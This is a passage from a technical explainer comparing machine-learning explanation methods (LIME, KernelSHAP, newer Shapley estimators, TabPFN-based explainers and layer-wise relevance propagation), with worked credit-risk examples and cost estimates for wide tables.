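| A coefficient measures | Average effect of adding the column, over all orders | Average prediction with the column inside the row's quartile, minus the average outside it |

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

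With enough samples, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values, for which Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula. Because LIME samples every column independently and its weights are a product of one factor per column, each coefficient is the difference between two weighted averages of the prediction, one over samples whose value in that column falls in the same bin as the explained row's and one over the remaining samples. For a linear model, the coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a column that the model ignores gets zero.

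However, LIME's explanations depend only on which bins the row falls into. Two rows in the same bins get the same explanation, while a tiny change that moves a value across a bin boundary can change the explanation completely. For example, if a column's values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the model adds 2 points per unit, LIME gives a value of 49 a score of −33.3, because values between 25 and 50 are lower on average than values in the other three bins. It gives a value of 51 a score of +33.3. KernelSHAP gives −2 and +2.

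A threshold inside a bin can even reverse the sign of LIME's score. Suppose the model adds 1 point if the same column is above 40, and the row's value is 45. The row gets the point, and KernelSHAP gives the column a score of +0.4. LIME gives it about −0.3, because only about 35% of its sampled values in the 25 to 50 bin exceed 40, compared with two thirds in the other three bins. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that LIME produces misleading artefacts of this general kind on decision trees, which consist of thresholds.

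LIME's scores also depend on the kernel width. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that changing a parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. This can happen when two columns interact. Suppose that when column A is in its current bin, it adds 10 points if column B is also in its current bin and subtracts 10 otherwise. For the row being explained, column A adds 10. If the table has only these two columns, LIME's default width of 1.06 gives column A a score of −3.2, a width of 0.67 gives zero, and a width of 0.4 gives +7.7.

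In a table of 500 columns, the average sampled row matches the explained row in only 125 columns, and few samples come much closer. A narrow width such as 0.67 is therefore impractical, because it would put nearly all the weight on a handful of the 5,000 samples. At the default width of 16.8, about 95% of the samples have weights within 7% of each other, so the distance weighting has almost no effect. LIME then measures average effects across the whole table rather than effects near the explained row, and column A scores −5.

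### The cost for 500 columns

According to the current SHAP documentation, KernelSHAP's automatic setting uses 2,048 coalitions plus twice the number of columns, or 3,048 for a table with 500 columns. With 100 background rows, one explanation needs 304,800 model calls, which take 30.5 seconds at 0.1 milliseconds per call. LIME's 5,000 calls take 0.5 seconds. Explaining 10,000 rows takes about 85 hours with KernelSHAP and 83 minutes with LIME. These times exclude fitting the linear model, which adds relatively little when the model being explained is slow.

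Most of KernelSHAP's extra computation comes from the background data. The SHAP library has no default number of background rows. For larger problems, its documentation suggests using a single reference row or summarizing the data with k-means clustering, which replaces the data with a few typical rows. With one reference row, KernelSHAP needs only 3,048 calls and is faster than LIME. The R package *kernelshap* uses up to 200 background rows by default. It also computes exact values for tables of up to eight columns, which have at most 256 coalitions.

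For a wide table, KernelSHAP's default column selection matters more than its default sample size. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP has by default kept only ten columns and given all others a score of zero. The ten scores must still add up to the full difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In an extreme case where each of the 500 columns adds 0.1 points, every column should score 0.1, but the default would give ten columns an average of 5 points each. Setting the option `l1_reg` to 0 turns this selection off.

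LIME also shows ten columns by default, but this does much less harm. Its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and because it samples the columns independently, leaving some out of the linear model hardly changes the other coefficients.

### What too few coalitions do to the scores

The borrower shows how much can depend on the draw. Suppose KernelSHAP draws only two partial coalitions:

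| Coalitions drawn | Late payment | High balance | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment alone; new job alone | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| High balance alone; new job alone | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Late payment with high balance; new job alone | Undetermined | Undetermined | 10 |
| All six | 35 | 15 | 10 |

In the third draw, the regression determines only that the scores for the late payment and the high balance add up to 50. Mayer and Wüthrich note that sampled KernelSHAP always carries some risk of this, because the drawn coalitions may not determine a unique solution. In the first two draws, the solution is unique but wrong. The scores still sum to 60 because the constraint forces them to, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

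Mayer and Wüthrich proved that, with larger samples, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions, so halving it takes four times as many model calls. Their result can also be used to estimate the error from the coalitions already drawn. In a four-feature example, this estimate was accurate with 256 samples.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives how many sampled coalitions are sufficient for the leading error term, which is the variance divided by the number of samples, to describe nearly all of the error. For a table with n features, the number is of order n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP, a variant that draws all coalition sizes equally often. These bounds assume that v(S) stays within fixed limits and that the variance, summed over all features, is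 of order n.

The bounds don't guarantee a small error. They also leave out constant factors, so they can't be converted into a number of coalitions for 500 columns. For that many columns, log² n is about 39, which suggests that LeverageSHAP may become predictable with far fewer coalitions than KernelSHAP. But both bounds are upper limits, so KernelSHAP may need far fewer coalitions than its bound.

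### Paired sampling and newer estimators

The improvement that requires the least extra computation is *paired sampling*, which draws each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other columns. In the borrower model, the late payment alone gives a prediction of 30, and the other two features together give 20. The difference is 10, which equals the late payment's Shapley value minus those of the other two features (35 − 15 − 10). The new job alone gives 20 and its complement gives 60, so the difference is −40, which equals 10 − 35 − 15. Together with the total of 60, these two pairs determine all three scores exactly.

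Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this works whenever no interaction involves more than two features and the sample determines a unique solution. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing also helps more generally. Any v can be split into a part that changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement and a part that stays the same. Only the first part affects the Shapley values, and pairing keeps the second part from disturbing the estimate. However, m paired coalitions provide only m/2 independent observations, so unpaired sampling could do better in principle, though it did worse on every dataset they tested.

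Their own method, OddSHAP, adds interactions to the regression. It first fits boosted trees to the sampled values of v(S) to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression that includes those interactions and ignores everything that cancels in the pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with other estimators on XGBoost classifiers, for which TreeSHAP supplied the exact answers. Three of the datasets were real tables with 30 to 101 columns. The methods drew between 74 and 110 coalitions per column, and the errors below are mean squared errors relative to OddSHAP's:

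| Dataset | Columns | Coalitions | OddSHAP | RegressionMSR | LeverageSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 1 | 71 | 7.6 | 26 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 5,864 | 1 | 4.1 | 10.7 | 60 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 1 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 21 |

RegressionMSR also fits boosted trees to the sampled values, then uses sampling to correct the remaining error. Permutation sampling adds the columns one at a time in random orders. These errors are squared, so LeverageSHAP's typical error was about 2.4 to 3.3 times OddSHAP's.

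OddSHAP's advantage may be smaller for other models, because it uses boosted trees to find interactions and all of these tables had boosted-tree models. On the benchmark's two neural networks, with 14 and 16 features, LeverageSHAP's squared error was only 1.7 and 2.7 times OddSHAP's. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Verified SHAP* that sampling estimates in general can be inaccurate for highly non-linear models or strong interactions. Their method computes guaranteed bounds on Shapley values but needs the network's weights, so it can't be used on a query-only model.

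All of the tests used far fewer than 500 columns. At that width, KernelSHAP's default of 3,048 coalitions is about six per column. With fewer than ten per column, OddSHAP skips its regression and returns the TreeSHAP values of the boosted trees it fitted to the samples. Sampling 100 coalitions per column, as in the benchmark, would require 5 million model calls with 100 background rows, or more than eight minutes per explanation. The running time of OddSHAP's regression also grows with the cube of the number of coalitions unless the user limits the number of interactions.

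In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values to find confounders, variables that influence both who receives a treatment and how the patient fares. They held the number of coalitions at 1,024 while increasing the number of variables. KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR identified the true confounders more reliably than MSR, a simpler method that averages the sampled values without a regression, and the gap widened as the number of variables grew. In tests with 25, 50, 75 and 100 variables, using more coalitions gave better rankings. It also improved the results with 200 variables, but they stayed worse than on the smaller problems.

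These experiments measured how well known confounders were recovered in synthetic data, so they provide little evidence about the size of the errors when explaining a prediction. The pattern is still a reason for caution with wide tables, because the number of coalitions that works for 25 columns may produce an unreliable ranking for 200.

### Why repeated LIME runs disagree

*S-LIME* (2021) tested LIME on a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. Because LIME samples randomly, repeated explanations of one test case, each with 1,000 samples, selected different sets of five top features. Using lasso regression to select the features made the problem worse by increasing the chance of picking irrelevant ones. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) found LIME's explanations uninformative for a boosted model with 100 features.

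The standard regression formula gives an estimate of LIME's error on 500 columns. If the gap between LIME's linear model and the actual predictions has a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 5,000 samples each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.34 points. If most of the 500 columns have no effect, the largest of their random scores will be around 1 point, so a real effect of half a point is hard to tell apart from noise. With 1,000 samples, the standard error rises to about 1 point and the largest random score to about 3.

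Using fewer samples saves time, but *BayLIME* (2020) notes that fewer model queries make repeated explanations less consistent. More samples help, although *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know in advance how many are enough.

A narrow kernel width adds to the instability because fewer samples carry significant weight. In experiments on images, *GLIME* (2023) found that LIME was more stable at small widths without the weighting. Its own method instead draws samples near the input, and gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. That may well be too few for a 500-column table, since an ordinary linear regression needs more samples than columns.

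*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the random seed so that LIME returns the same explanation each time. This is useful for audits, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. A better check is to run LIME several times with different seeds and trust only the columns whose weights keep their sign and approximate rank.

Much of LIME's reputation for instability comes from the small number of calls it makes. If it used the 304,800 calls that KernelSHAP needs, its standard error in the example would fall from 0.34 to 0.04 points. The effects of the bins and the kernel width would remain, since they don't depend on the number of samples.

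### Correlated columns and unrealistic rows

Both methods query the model on rows that may be impossible, but LIME does this much more often. KernelSHAP fills in all of a row's missing values from the same background row, so those values fit together. It breaks a link between two columns only if one keeps its value and the other is replaced. LIME samples every column separately, so it breaks every link.

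Suppose two columns always fall in the same quartile, as age and years of work experience might come close to doing. LIME's samples put them in different quartiles 75% of the time. With 500 columns and coalitions drawn according to the Shapley kernel, KernelSHAP replaces only one column of a given pair in about 15% of coalitions. The replacement value comes from a background row and falls in a different quartile three times out of four, so the pair is mismatched in about 11% of completed rows. That rate is much lower than LIME's, but a table of 500 columns can have thousands of correlated pairs, and most completed rows will probably contain mismatches in at least some of them.

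The model extrapolates when it predicts on unrealistic rows. A larger sample gives a more precise average of these predictions but doesn't make them more reliable. Sarpong and Commey list such rows among the common causes of failure and ask researchers to report how they filled in missing features or sampled the altered inputs.

Fitting the local model on real training rows near the one being explained avoids invented rows. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a method that does this, choosing the rows by clustering and nearest neighbours. The method also removes the random sampling, but the approximation can be poor where there are few training rows, which probably includes most of the table when it has 500 columns.

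### Grouping columns and the price of each remedy

Grouping related columns reduces computation and preserves some of the correlations between columns. If a user sorts the 500 columns into ten groups, such as income, payment history and employment, there are only 1,024 coalitions. KernelSHAP can evaluate all of them with 100 background rows in about ten seconds, so there is no error from sampling coalitions. Columns in the same group keep or lose their values together, which preserves correlations within a group but can still break those between groups. However, each group gets only one score, and someone has to choose the groups.

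The SHAP library can also cluster columns by their correlation and restrict the coalitions to those that respect the clusters. Each column still gets its own score, called an *Owen value*, which can differ from its ordinary Shapley value because the method considers fewer coalitions.

Users who need ordinary scores for single columns can use permutation sampling, which takes fairly little computation. It adds the columns in one random order and then in the reverse order, which takes about 1,000 coalitions for 500 columns. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one such pair of orders gives exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two columns, and they prefer this method to KernelSHAP. For more complex models, the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues favors LeverageSHAP over permutation sampling, which had 3 to 6 times the squared error on the three real tables.

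| Settings for 500 columns | Model calls | Time at 0.1 ms per call |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, default coalitions, one reference row | 3,048 | 0.3 s |
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | 0.5 s |
| LIME, ten runs with different seeds | 50,000 | 5 s |
| One random order and its reverse, 100 background rows | about 100,000 | 10 s |
| Ten groups, all coalitions, 100 background rows | 102,400 | 10 s |
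| KernelSHAP, default coalitions, 100 background rows | 304,800 | 30 s |
| 100 coalitions per column, 100 background rows | 5,000,000 | 8 min 20 s |

If the columns fall into natural groups, the grouped calculation is the best place to start. It takes a third of the time of default KernelSHAP, and a second run can divide the highest-scoring group into individual columns. LIME at its default settings is better for a quick search for columns with large effects, which the user can then check by changing their values and querying the model.

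## A pretrained transformer for tables: explanations when each prediction is slow

In the 500-column example, a model call took 0.1 milliseconds. A single call to TabPFN, a neural network that can make predictions for tables it has never seen, can take seconds or minutes, and sampling methods make thousands of calls.

TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model* that its developers trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Its weights stay fixed after that training. To predict the label of a new row, the network takes in that row together with the labelled training rows and produces the prediction in one forward pass. Because it is a transformer, it combines information across the training rows in every pass.

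These models have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, ranks the newest version first on TabArena, a collection of 51 tables. Tuned conventional neural networks did better on very large tables and on tables where the test rows come from a later period or a new group.

### Reading the training rows only once

Tabular foundation models take little time to train and a long time to predict, the reverse of boosted trees. Christoph Molnar's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* (2026) describes a laptop test of one such model, TabICL, with 700 training rows and 300 test rows. Measuring how much accuracy depends on each column took 26 rounds of predictions and 104 seconds, or 4 seconds per round. At that rate, 2,048 separate calls would take more than two hours. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports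 that a single pass with a million training rows takes about 107 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor.

Much of the computation in each prediction does not depend on the row being predicted. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) count the connections the first TabPFN has to compute. With n training rows and m new rows, there are n(n − 1)/2 connections among the training rows and n × m between training rows and new rows. For 1,000 training rows and one new row, the total is 500,500. Predicting 10,000 of KernelSHAP's altered rows in one batch takes 10.5 million connections, or about 1,050 per row, which is fewer per row by a factor of almost 480.

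A cache stores the intermediate results for the training rows so that later calls don't have to recompute them. With its cache, TabPFN-3 takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row in batches of 100. Prior Labs reports that the cache makes Shapley values up to 120 times faster to compute, at 1.08 seconds per explained row for a table of 200,000 rows and 500 columns.

By default, the explainer described in Prior Labs' *Interpretability* documentation fills each missing column with one fixed value. Drawing values from background rows instead is 50 to 100 times slower and, according to the documentation, brings little gain for TabPFN. But with the default, any column whose actual value equals the fixed one scores zero. The documentation also suggests 512 to 2,048 coalitions for tables with more than 20 columns. For a table with 500 columns, that is one to four coalitions per column, far below the 74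 to 110 that Fumagalli and colleagues used in their benchmark.

The cache can also change the predictions. TabPFN-3 stores it at reduced precision by default, and *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) found that this shifts predicted probabilities by up to 0.14, which is larger than many attributions. Anyone contesting a decision should therefore compute the explanation with the same cache setting that produced the decision.

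### Dropping columns instead of filling them in

Because TabPFN needs no training on a new table, it can also make predictions with columns left out. Rundel and colleagues delete those columns from both the training rows and the new row, then run the network again. This avoids unrealistic rows, but the scores then describe what TabPFN would have predicted if it had never seen a column, and a correlated column can make up for the missing one.

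Whether dropping columns or filling them in takes less computation depends on how many rows need explaining. With 1,000 training rows, 1,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, explaining one row takes about 500 million connections if columns are dropped and 100 million if they are filled in, by Rundel and colleagues' count. For 1,000 rows, dropping takes 1.5 billion and filling in takes 100 billion.

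shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, a guide to a Python library for Shapley values, calls dropping columns inexpensive and demonstrates it on a tiny table. Prior Labs now recommends filling in, since the cache is useless when the training columns change with every coalition. On large tables that advice seems right.

### ShapPFN: a model that outputs its own Shapley values

Another approach is to build the explanation into the network. Sena and Azevedo (2026) introduced ShapPFN in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*. It outputs a base value and one score per column, and its prediction is the sum of these numbers, although each score can depend on the whole row.

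Many sets of scores have the right sum, so the network has to learn which set contains the Shapley values. During training, the software picks random coalitions of columns to keep, fills the other columns with values from random rows and averages the resulting predictions. It then penalises the network if the base value plus the kept columns' scores differs from that average, using the same weights as KernelSHAP's regression. The idea comes from *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025), which trained a separate ViaSHAP model for each dataset.

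Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's scores with KernelSHAP's on 14 tables, explaining 50 rows of each with 150 background rows. KernelSHAP took 610 seconds per table on average and ShapPFN 0.06 seconds. The scores agreed closely, with an average R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the penalty, R² fell to 0.18, even though the scores still added up to the prediction.

Three slow tables account for almost 90% of the total time, so the median of 114 seconds is more typical than the 610 seconds. KernelSHAP took about 130 times as long on a table about cars (4,016 seconds) as on one about jungle chess (31 seconds), though both have six input columns and a label.

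The paper doesn't explain this gap, but the way the software encodes categories may be a cause. The car table's six columns are all categorical, with 21 categories in total. If each category became a separate yes/no column, KernelSHAP's default would rise from 62 partial coalitions to 2,090, about 34 times as many, and wider rows also slow each call. The tic-tac-toe table, which is also entirely categorical, was the second slowest at 2,414 seconds.

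The comparison covers only tables with 4 to 10 input columns, because KernelSHAP took too long on wider ones. ShapPFN was trained on synthetic tables with 2 to 5 input columns and at most 200 rows. Its predictions held up on wider tables, but nobody has checked its explanations on those tables.

ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so using it means giving up a more accurate model. On a broader set of tables, its average ROC-AUC was 0.848, compared with 0.872 for TabPFN v2. (ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Producing explanations probably doesn't cause the gap, since a similar small network trained without them also scored 0.848. A bigger ShapPFN might close it. For now, a random forest is a strong alternative, since it scored 0.851 in the same test and TreeSHAP can explain it exactly.

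### When a trained explainer pays off

ShapPFN is an example of a *trained explainer*, which requires a lot of computation once and almost none per explanation. If training takes C seconds, sampling takes s seconds per explanation and the trained explainer takes e seconds, training pays off after

$$N=\frac{C}{s-e}$$

explanations. Pretraining ShapPFN took about 3,000 seconds, compared with 250 for the similar network without explanations, so C is 2,750. ShapPFN's own time per row is about a thousandth of a second, so e hardly matters. If all these times come from comparable hardware and the tuning runs count as free, the break-even points are:

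| KernelSHAP time taken from | Seconds per row | Rows needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Car table | 80 | 34 |
| Average of 14 tables | 12.2 | 225 |
| Median of 14 tables | 2.3 | 1,200 |
| Jungle chess table | 0.62 | 4,400 |
| Blood transfusion table | 0.07 | 39,000 |

These rows can come from any number of tables, because ShapPFN needs no further training for a new one. Someone who downloads a pretrained network skips the 2,750 seconds of training. Training is less worthwhile when sampling is faster. At the cached TabPFN-3's 1.08 seconds per row, training would save time only after about 2,500 rows.

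Most trained explainers work for only one model. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained one for an image classifier in about 4.5 hours. Including training, it saves time after 1,190 images compared with a method that takes 13.6 seconds per image, and after 19,190 images compared with one that takes 0.86 seconds. It never saves time compared with Grad-CAM, which took 0.014 seconds per image while the trained explainer took 0.016, so the only reason to train it instead of using Grad-CAM would be better explanations.

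An explainer of this kind can also go out of date. Schinagl and colleagues retrained their classifier on images in which a white circle accompanied every pair of sunglasses, so it learned to rely on the circle. The old explainer kept highlighting the usual features. The circle appeared in its explanations only after a few correction steps that used gradients from the new classifier. ShapPFN avoids this problem because its scores are part of the prediction.

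### TabPFN as a tool for explaining other models

TabPFN can also help to explain a model that is itself fast. *Conditional* Shapley values use the realistic kind of filling, so v(S) is the model's average prediction among rows that share the known values. Estimating that average normally means training a separate regression model for every coalition. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, replace all this training with TabPFN:

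1. Run the model being explained on the training rows and record its predictions.
2. For each coalition, give TabPFN only the columns in that coalition, with the recorded predictions as labels.
3. Let TabPFN predict the label of the row being explained. The result is v(S).
4. Insert these values into the Shapley formula.

For the 100 borrowers from the TreeSHAP comparison, TabPFN should predict a risk of about 64, the average prediction among late payers, when given only the late-payment column.

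Olsen and Christensen tested this on five real tables with 7 to 14 columns. They measured the average squared difference between the full prediction and the estimated v(S), which cannot reach zero because a coalition lacks some of the information. TabPFN had the lowest error on three tables, all with smooth models. On the abalone shellfish data, which has eight columns, its error was 1.142, compared with 1.180 for the best earlier method. TabPFN took 4 minutes and the earlier method about 12 hours, but TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier method on a CPU.

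TabPFN did worse on the two tree-based models, whose predictions change in jumps. The paper describes TabPFN as only slightly behind on these models, which is fair for the census table (an error of 0.029 against 0.026) but not for the wine table. On the wine table, its lowest error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for separately trained random forests.

The method still has to evaluate every coalition. The census table's 14 columns give 16,384 of them, and explaining 162 of its rows took about three days with TabPFN's default of eight passes per prediction. With one pass, it took 11 hours and the error was nearly the same. The method suits someone who wants conditional values for a narrow table and a smooth model, and accepts that a column the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses.

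### ExplainerPFN: scores without access to the model

Someone refused a loan may be unable to query the lender's model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, try to estimate Shapley values from only a table of applicants and the model's predictions for them. They generated synthetic tables, trained a small neural network on each and computed its Shapley values. They then trained a transformer based on TabPFN to predict those values from the rows and predictions alone.

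On 11 real tables, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's scores and the exact SHAP values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. The estimates got worse as the number of columns grew, and the sizes of the scores were less reliable than their order.

An ordinary TabPFN beat ExplainerPFN on 7 of the 11 tables when Fonseca and Stoyanovich gave it ten SHAP explanations from the random forest as examples. With two examples, no method in their random forest test had a correlation above 0.41, although they claim that two can be enough for high accuracy.

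ExplainerPFN's scores are hard to call faithful, because the rows and predictions it receives don't determine which features the model uses. Suppose income and credit limit always rise together among the applicants. One lender's model uses only income, another's uses only credit limit, and both make the same predictions. ExplainerPFN receives identical data in both cases, so it returns identical scores, which must be wrong for at least one of the models. KernelSHAP would attribute the first model's predictions entirely to income and the second's entirely to credit limit.

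Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this, describing their scores as "true to the data" rather than "true to the model", and recommend the method for triage when nothing better is available. The predictions contain some information about the model, possibly a good deal when columns vary independently and the rows cover most combinations. Jacovi and Goldberg advise measuring faithfulness by degree, which would allow for this partial information, but a user without access to the model cannot tell whether the correlation is 0.10 or 0.90.

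This is a particular problem for audits, because ExplainerPFN estimates what a typical model would use, given the data, while an auditor is often looking for a model that does something unusual. Its scores may help an auditor decide which lender to question first, but they are not evidence of how that lender's model works.

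## A neural network on a table: relevance propagation against sampling

A bank that trains its own neural network has access to the weights, so it can use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the layers in one backward pass. KernelSHAP would need thousands of model calls to explain the same prediction. LRP is fast on a table of any width, but its scores depend on how the bank encoded its columns. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, two versions of SHAP for neural networks, take more computation than LRP but let the user choose what to compare a row with.

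### LRP on a network with three inputs

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Most networks then apply a function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Take an invented network that scores credit risk from a borrower's number of late payments, card balance in thousands and years in the current job. It has two hidden units, both with a ReLU:

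- unit A = 2 × late payments + 1 × balance − 1 × years in job
- unit B = 1 × late payments + 2 × balance.

The risk score is 3 × A + B. For a borrower with two late payments, a balance of 1 and three years in the job, A is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 and B is 2 + 2 = 4, so the score is 10.

LRP treats this 10 as relevance and distributes it backwards with the basic rule from Bach and colleagues:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i\,w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

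Here a_j is the value of unit or column j, w_jk is the weight from it to unit k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that unit k has already received. The rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum.

Unit A supplied 6 of the 10 points and unit B supplied 4, so their relevances are 6 and 4. The contributions to unit A sum to 2. Late payments contributed 4, so they receive 4/2 of the unit's 6 points, which is 12. The balance receives 1/2 of the 6 points, which is 3, and the years in the job receive −3/2 of them, which is −9.

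| | From unit A | From unit B | LRP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Card balance | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Years in job | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| **Sum** | **6** | **4** | **10** |

The total is 10 at the output, 10 across the hidden units and 10 across the columns. This is the conservation property.

### The epsilon rule and the bias

The basic rule fails when a unit's inputs cancel exactly, because the denominator is then zero. The *epsilon rule* adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

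$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i\,w_{ik}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i a_i\,w_{ik}\right)}\,R_k$$

A larger ε also shrinks the scores that pass through units whose inputs nearly cancel. Suppose the borrower has been in the job for 4.9 years instead of 3. Unit A's sum falls to 0.1 and the prediction to 4.3. The table shows the scores with and without an ε of 0.1 between the columns and the hidden units:

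| | 3 years, ε = 0 | 3 years, ε = 0.1 | 4.9 years, ε = 0 | 4.9 years, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 14 | 13.4 | 14 | 8.0 |
| Card balance | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Years in job | −9 | −8.6 | −14.7 | −7.4 |
| **Sum** | **10** | **9.6** | **4.3** | **4.1** |

When ε is above zero, some relevance disappears, so conservation holds only approximately. ε varies widely in practice. Julia-XAI's software manual, *LRP Rule Overview*, gives a default of one millionth, which prevents division by zero and changes little else. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used an ε of 1 in the last layer of its networks.

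Most units also add a constant, the *bias*, to their sum, and software handles it in one of two ways. Suppose unit A has a bias of 1, which raises the prediction from 10 to 13. Julia-XAI includes the bias in the denominator, so the columns keep their scores of 14, 5 and −9, which sum to 10, and the remaining 3 points are the bias's share. The other option leaves the bias out of the denominator, which spreads its share over the columns. Their scores become 20, 6.5 and −13.5, which sum to 13, although each column's effect on the prediction is unchanged.

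Leaving the bias out can even reverse signs. If the borrower has been in the job for six years and unit A has a bias of 3, the columns' contributions add up to −1, and the bias brings the unit's value to 2. The unit's relevance is 6. Late payments contribute 4, so they receive 4/(−1) of that relevance, or −24, as if they lowered the risk.

### What LRP compares a row with

In a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying each column's value by its gradient, as long as the bias stays in the denominator. In the example, one more late payment would add 7 points, so the row's two late payments get a score of 7 × 2 = 14. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) uses this equivalence to show that LRP implicitly compares each row with a row of zeros.

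The gradient describes only small changes, so the score can be wrong about large ones. Setting the balance to zero lowers the prediction by 5, and setting the years in the job to zero raises it by 9, as the LRP scores suggest. But setting late payments to zero lowers it by 8, not the 14 that the score suggests, because unit A switches off along the way and late payments matter much less after that.

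LRP always gives a column with the value 0 a relevance score of 0, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out. If a table codes "has never paid late" as 0, LRP cannot show that this column contributed to a low risk score.

Recoding a column also changes its score. Suppose the bank enters years in the job as the difference from an average of three years and adjusts the biases to match. The network makes the same predictions, but this borrower's value is now 0, so its score goes from −9 to 0. The first score compares the borrower with someone who has just started, and the second with an average employee. Which comparison is made depends on a preprocessing step that the person reading the explanation may not know about.

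### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP explicitly compare the explained prediction with those for background rows, as KernelSHAP does. DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT to distribute the difference between the explained prediction and each background row's prediction across the input features, then averages the scores over the background rows.

A background borrower who has no late payments but is otherwise identical has a risk score of 2, so there are 8 points to explain. Between the two borrowers, unit A's sum rises by 4, from −2 to 2, but its output rises by only 2, from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT's usual rule therefore halves everything that passes through unit A. Late payments get 4 × 1/2 × 3 = 6 points through unit A and 2 through unit B, which gives the correct total of 8.

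GradientSHAP instead samples gradients. For each sample, it picks a background row and a random point on the straight line from that row to the one being explained, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the two rows. With the same background borrower, the gradient for late payments is 1 on the first half of the line and 7 on the second. The rows differ by two late payments, so each sample gives either 2 or 14, and the average over many samples is 8. For one fixed background row, that average is the *Integrated Gradients* score.

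Both methods approximate the Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates. The next table adds a second background borrower, whose three values are all zero:

| | Late payments | Card balance | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 14 | 5 | −9 | 10 |
| Exact Shapley values, row of zeros | 10.5 | 4.5 | −5 | 10 |
| DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP, both background rows | 11 | 2.5 | −4.5 | 9 |
| Exact Shapley values, both background rows | 9.25 | 2.25 | −2.5 | 9 |

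The remaining error comes entirely from the borrower with three zeros. On the straight line between that borrower and the one being explained, unit A is always on. But the Shapley formula also uses mixed rows, including one with the balance and the years in the job but no late payments, which turns unit A off. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP never run the network on such rows. This saves computation and avoids some of the unrealistic inputs of KernelSHAP, but they can miss interactions between columns as a result.

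Both methods are exact for a linear model, where each score is the column's coefficient times the difference between the column's value and its background average. They are also exact for a ReLU network if no unit switches on or off among the rows used in the Shapley formula, and for any background row that differs from the explained row in only one column.

Given enough samples, GradientSHAP is also exact for models that sum a separate curve for each column and for models that sum products of different columns, such as income × age. It is exact for these products because it gives the same average as the integral behind Quadrature-TreeSHAP. That integral includes each column other than the one being explained with probability p, while GradientSHAP moves every column a fraction p of the way from its background value to its actual value. The two averages differ if a product contains a squared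 column.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because the method depends on how the layers are arranged. DeepSHAP inherits this weakness, but Integrated Gradients does not have it.

### The cost for 500 columns

LRP needs the same two passes for any number of columns, while DeepSHAP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass per background row.

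For the table with 500 columns and 0.1 milliseconds per model call, suppose that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass:

| | One explanation | 10,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3 ms | 3 s |
| DeepSHAP, 100 background rows | 30 ms | 5 min |
| KernelSHAP, default coalitions, 100 background rows | 30 s | 85 h |

DeepSHAP takes 100 times as long as LRP here but is about 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP. LRP's extra speed therefore matters only when there are very many explanations to compute or the network is very slow.

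The main drawback of the backward methods is the engineering work they require. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that someone has to design the backward pass for each type of layer. A network with an unusual layer may need new code, while KernelSHAP and LIME work on it unchanged.

### The first test of LRP on tables

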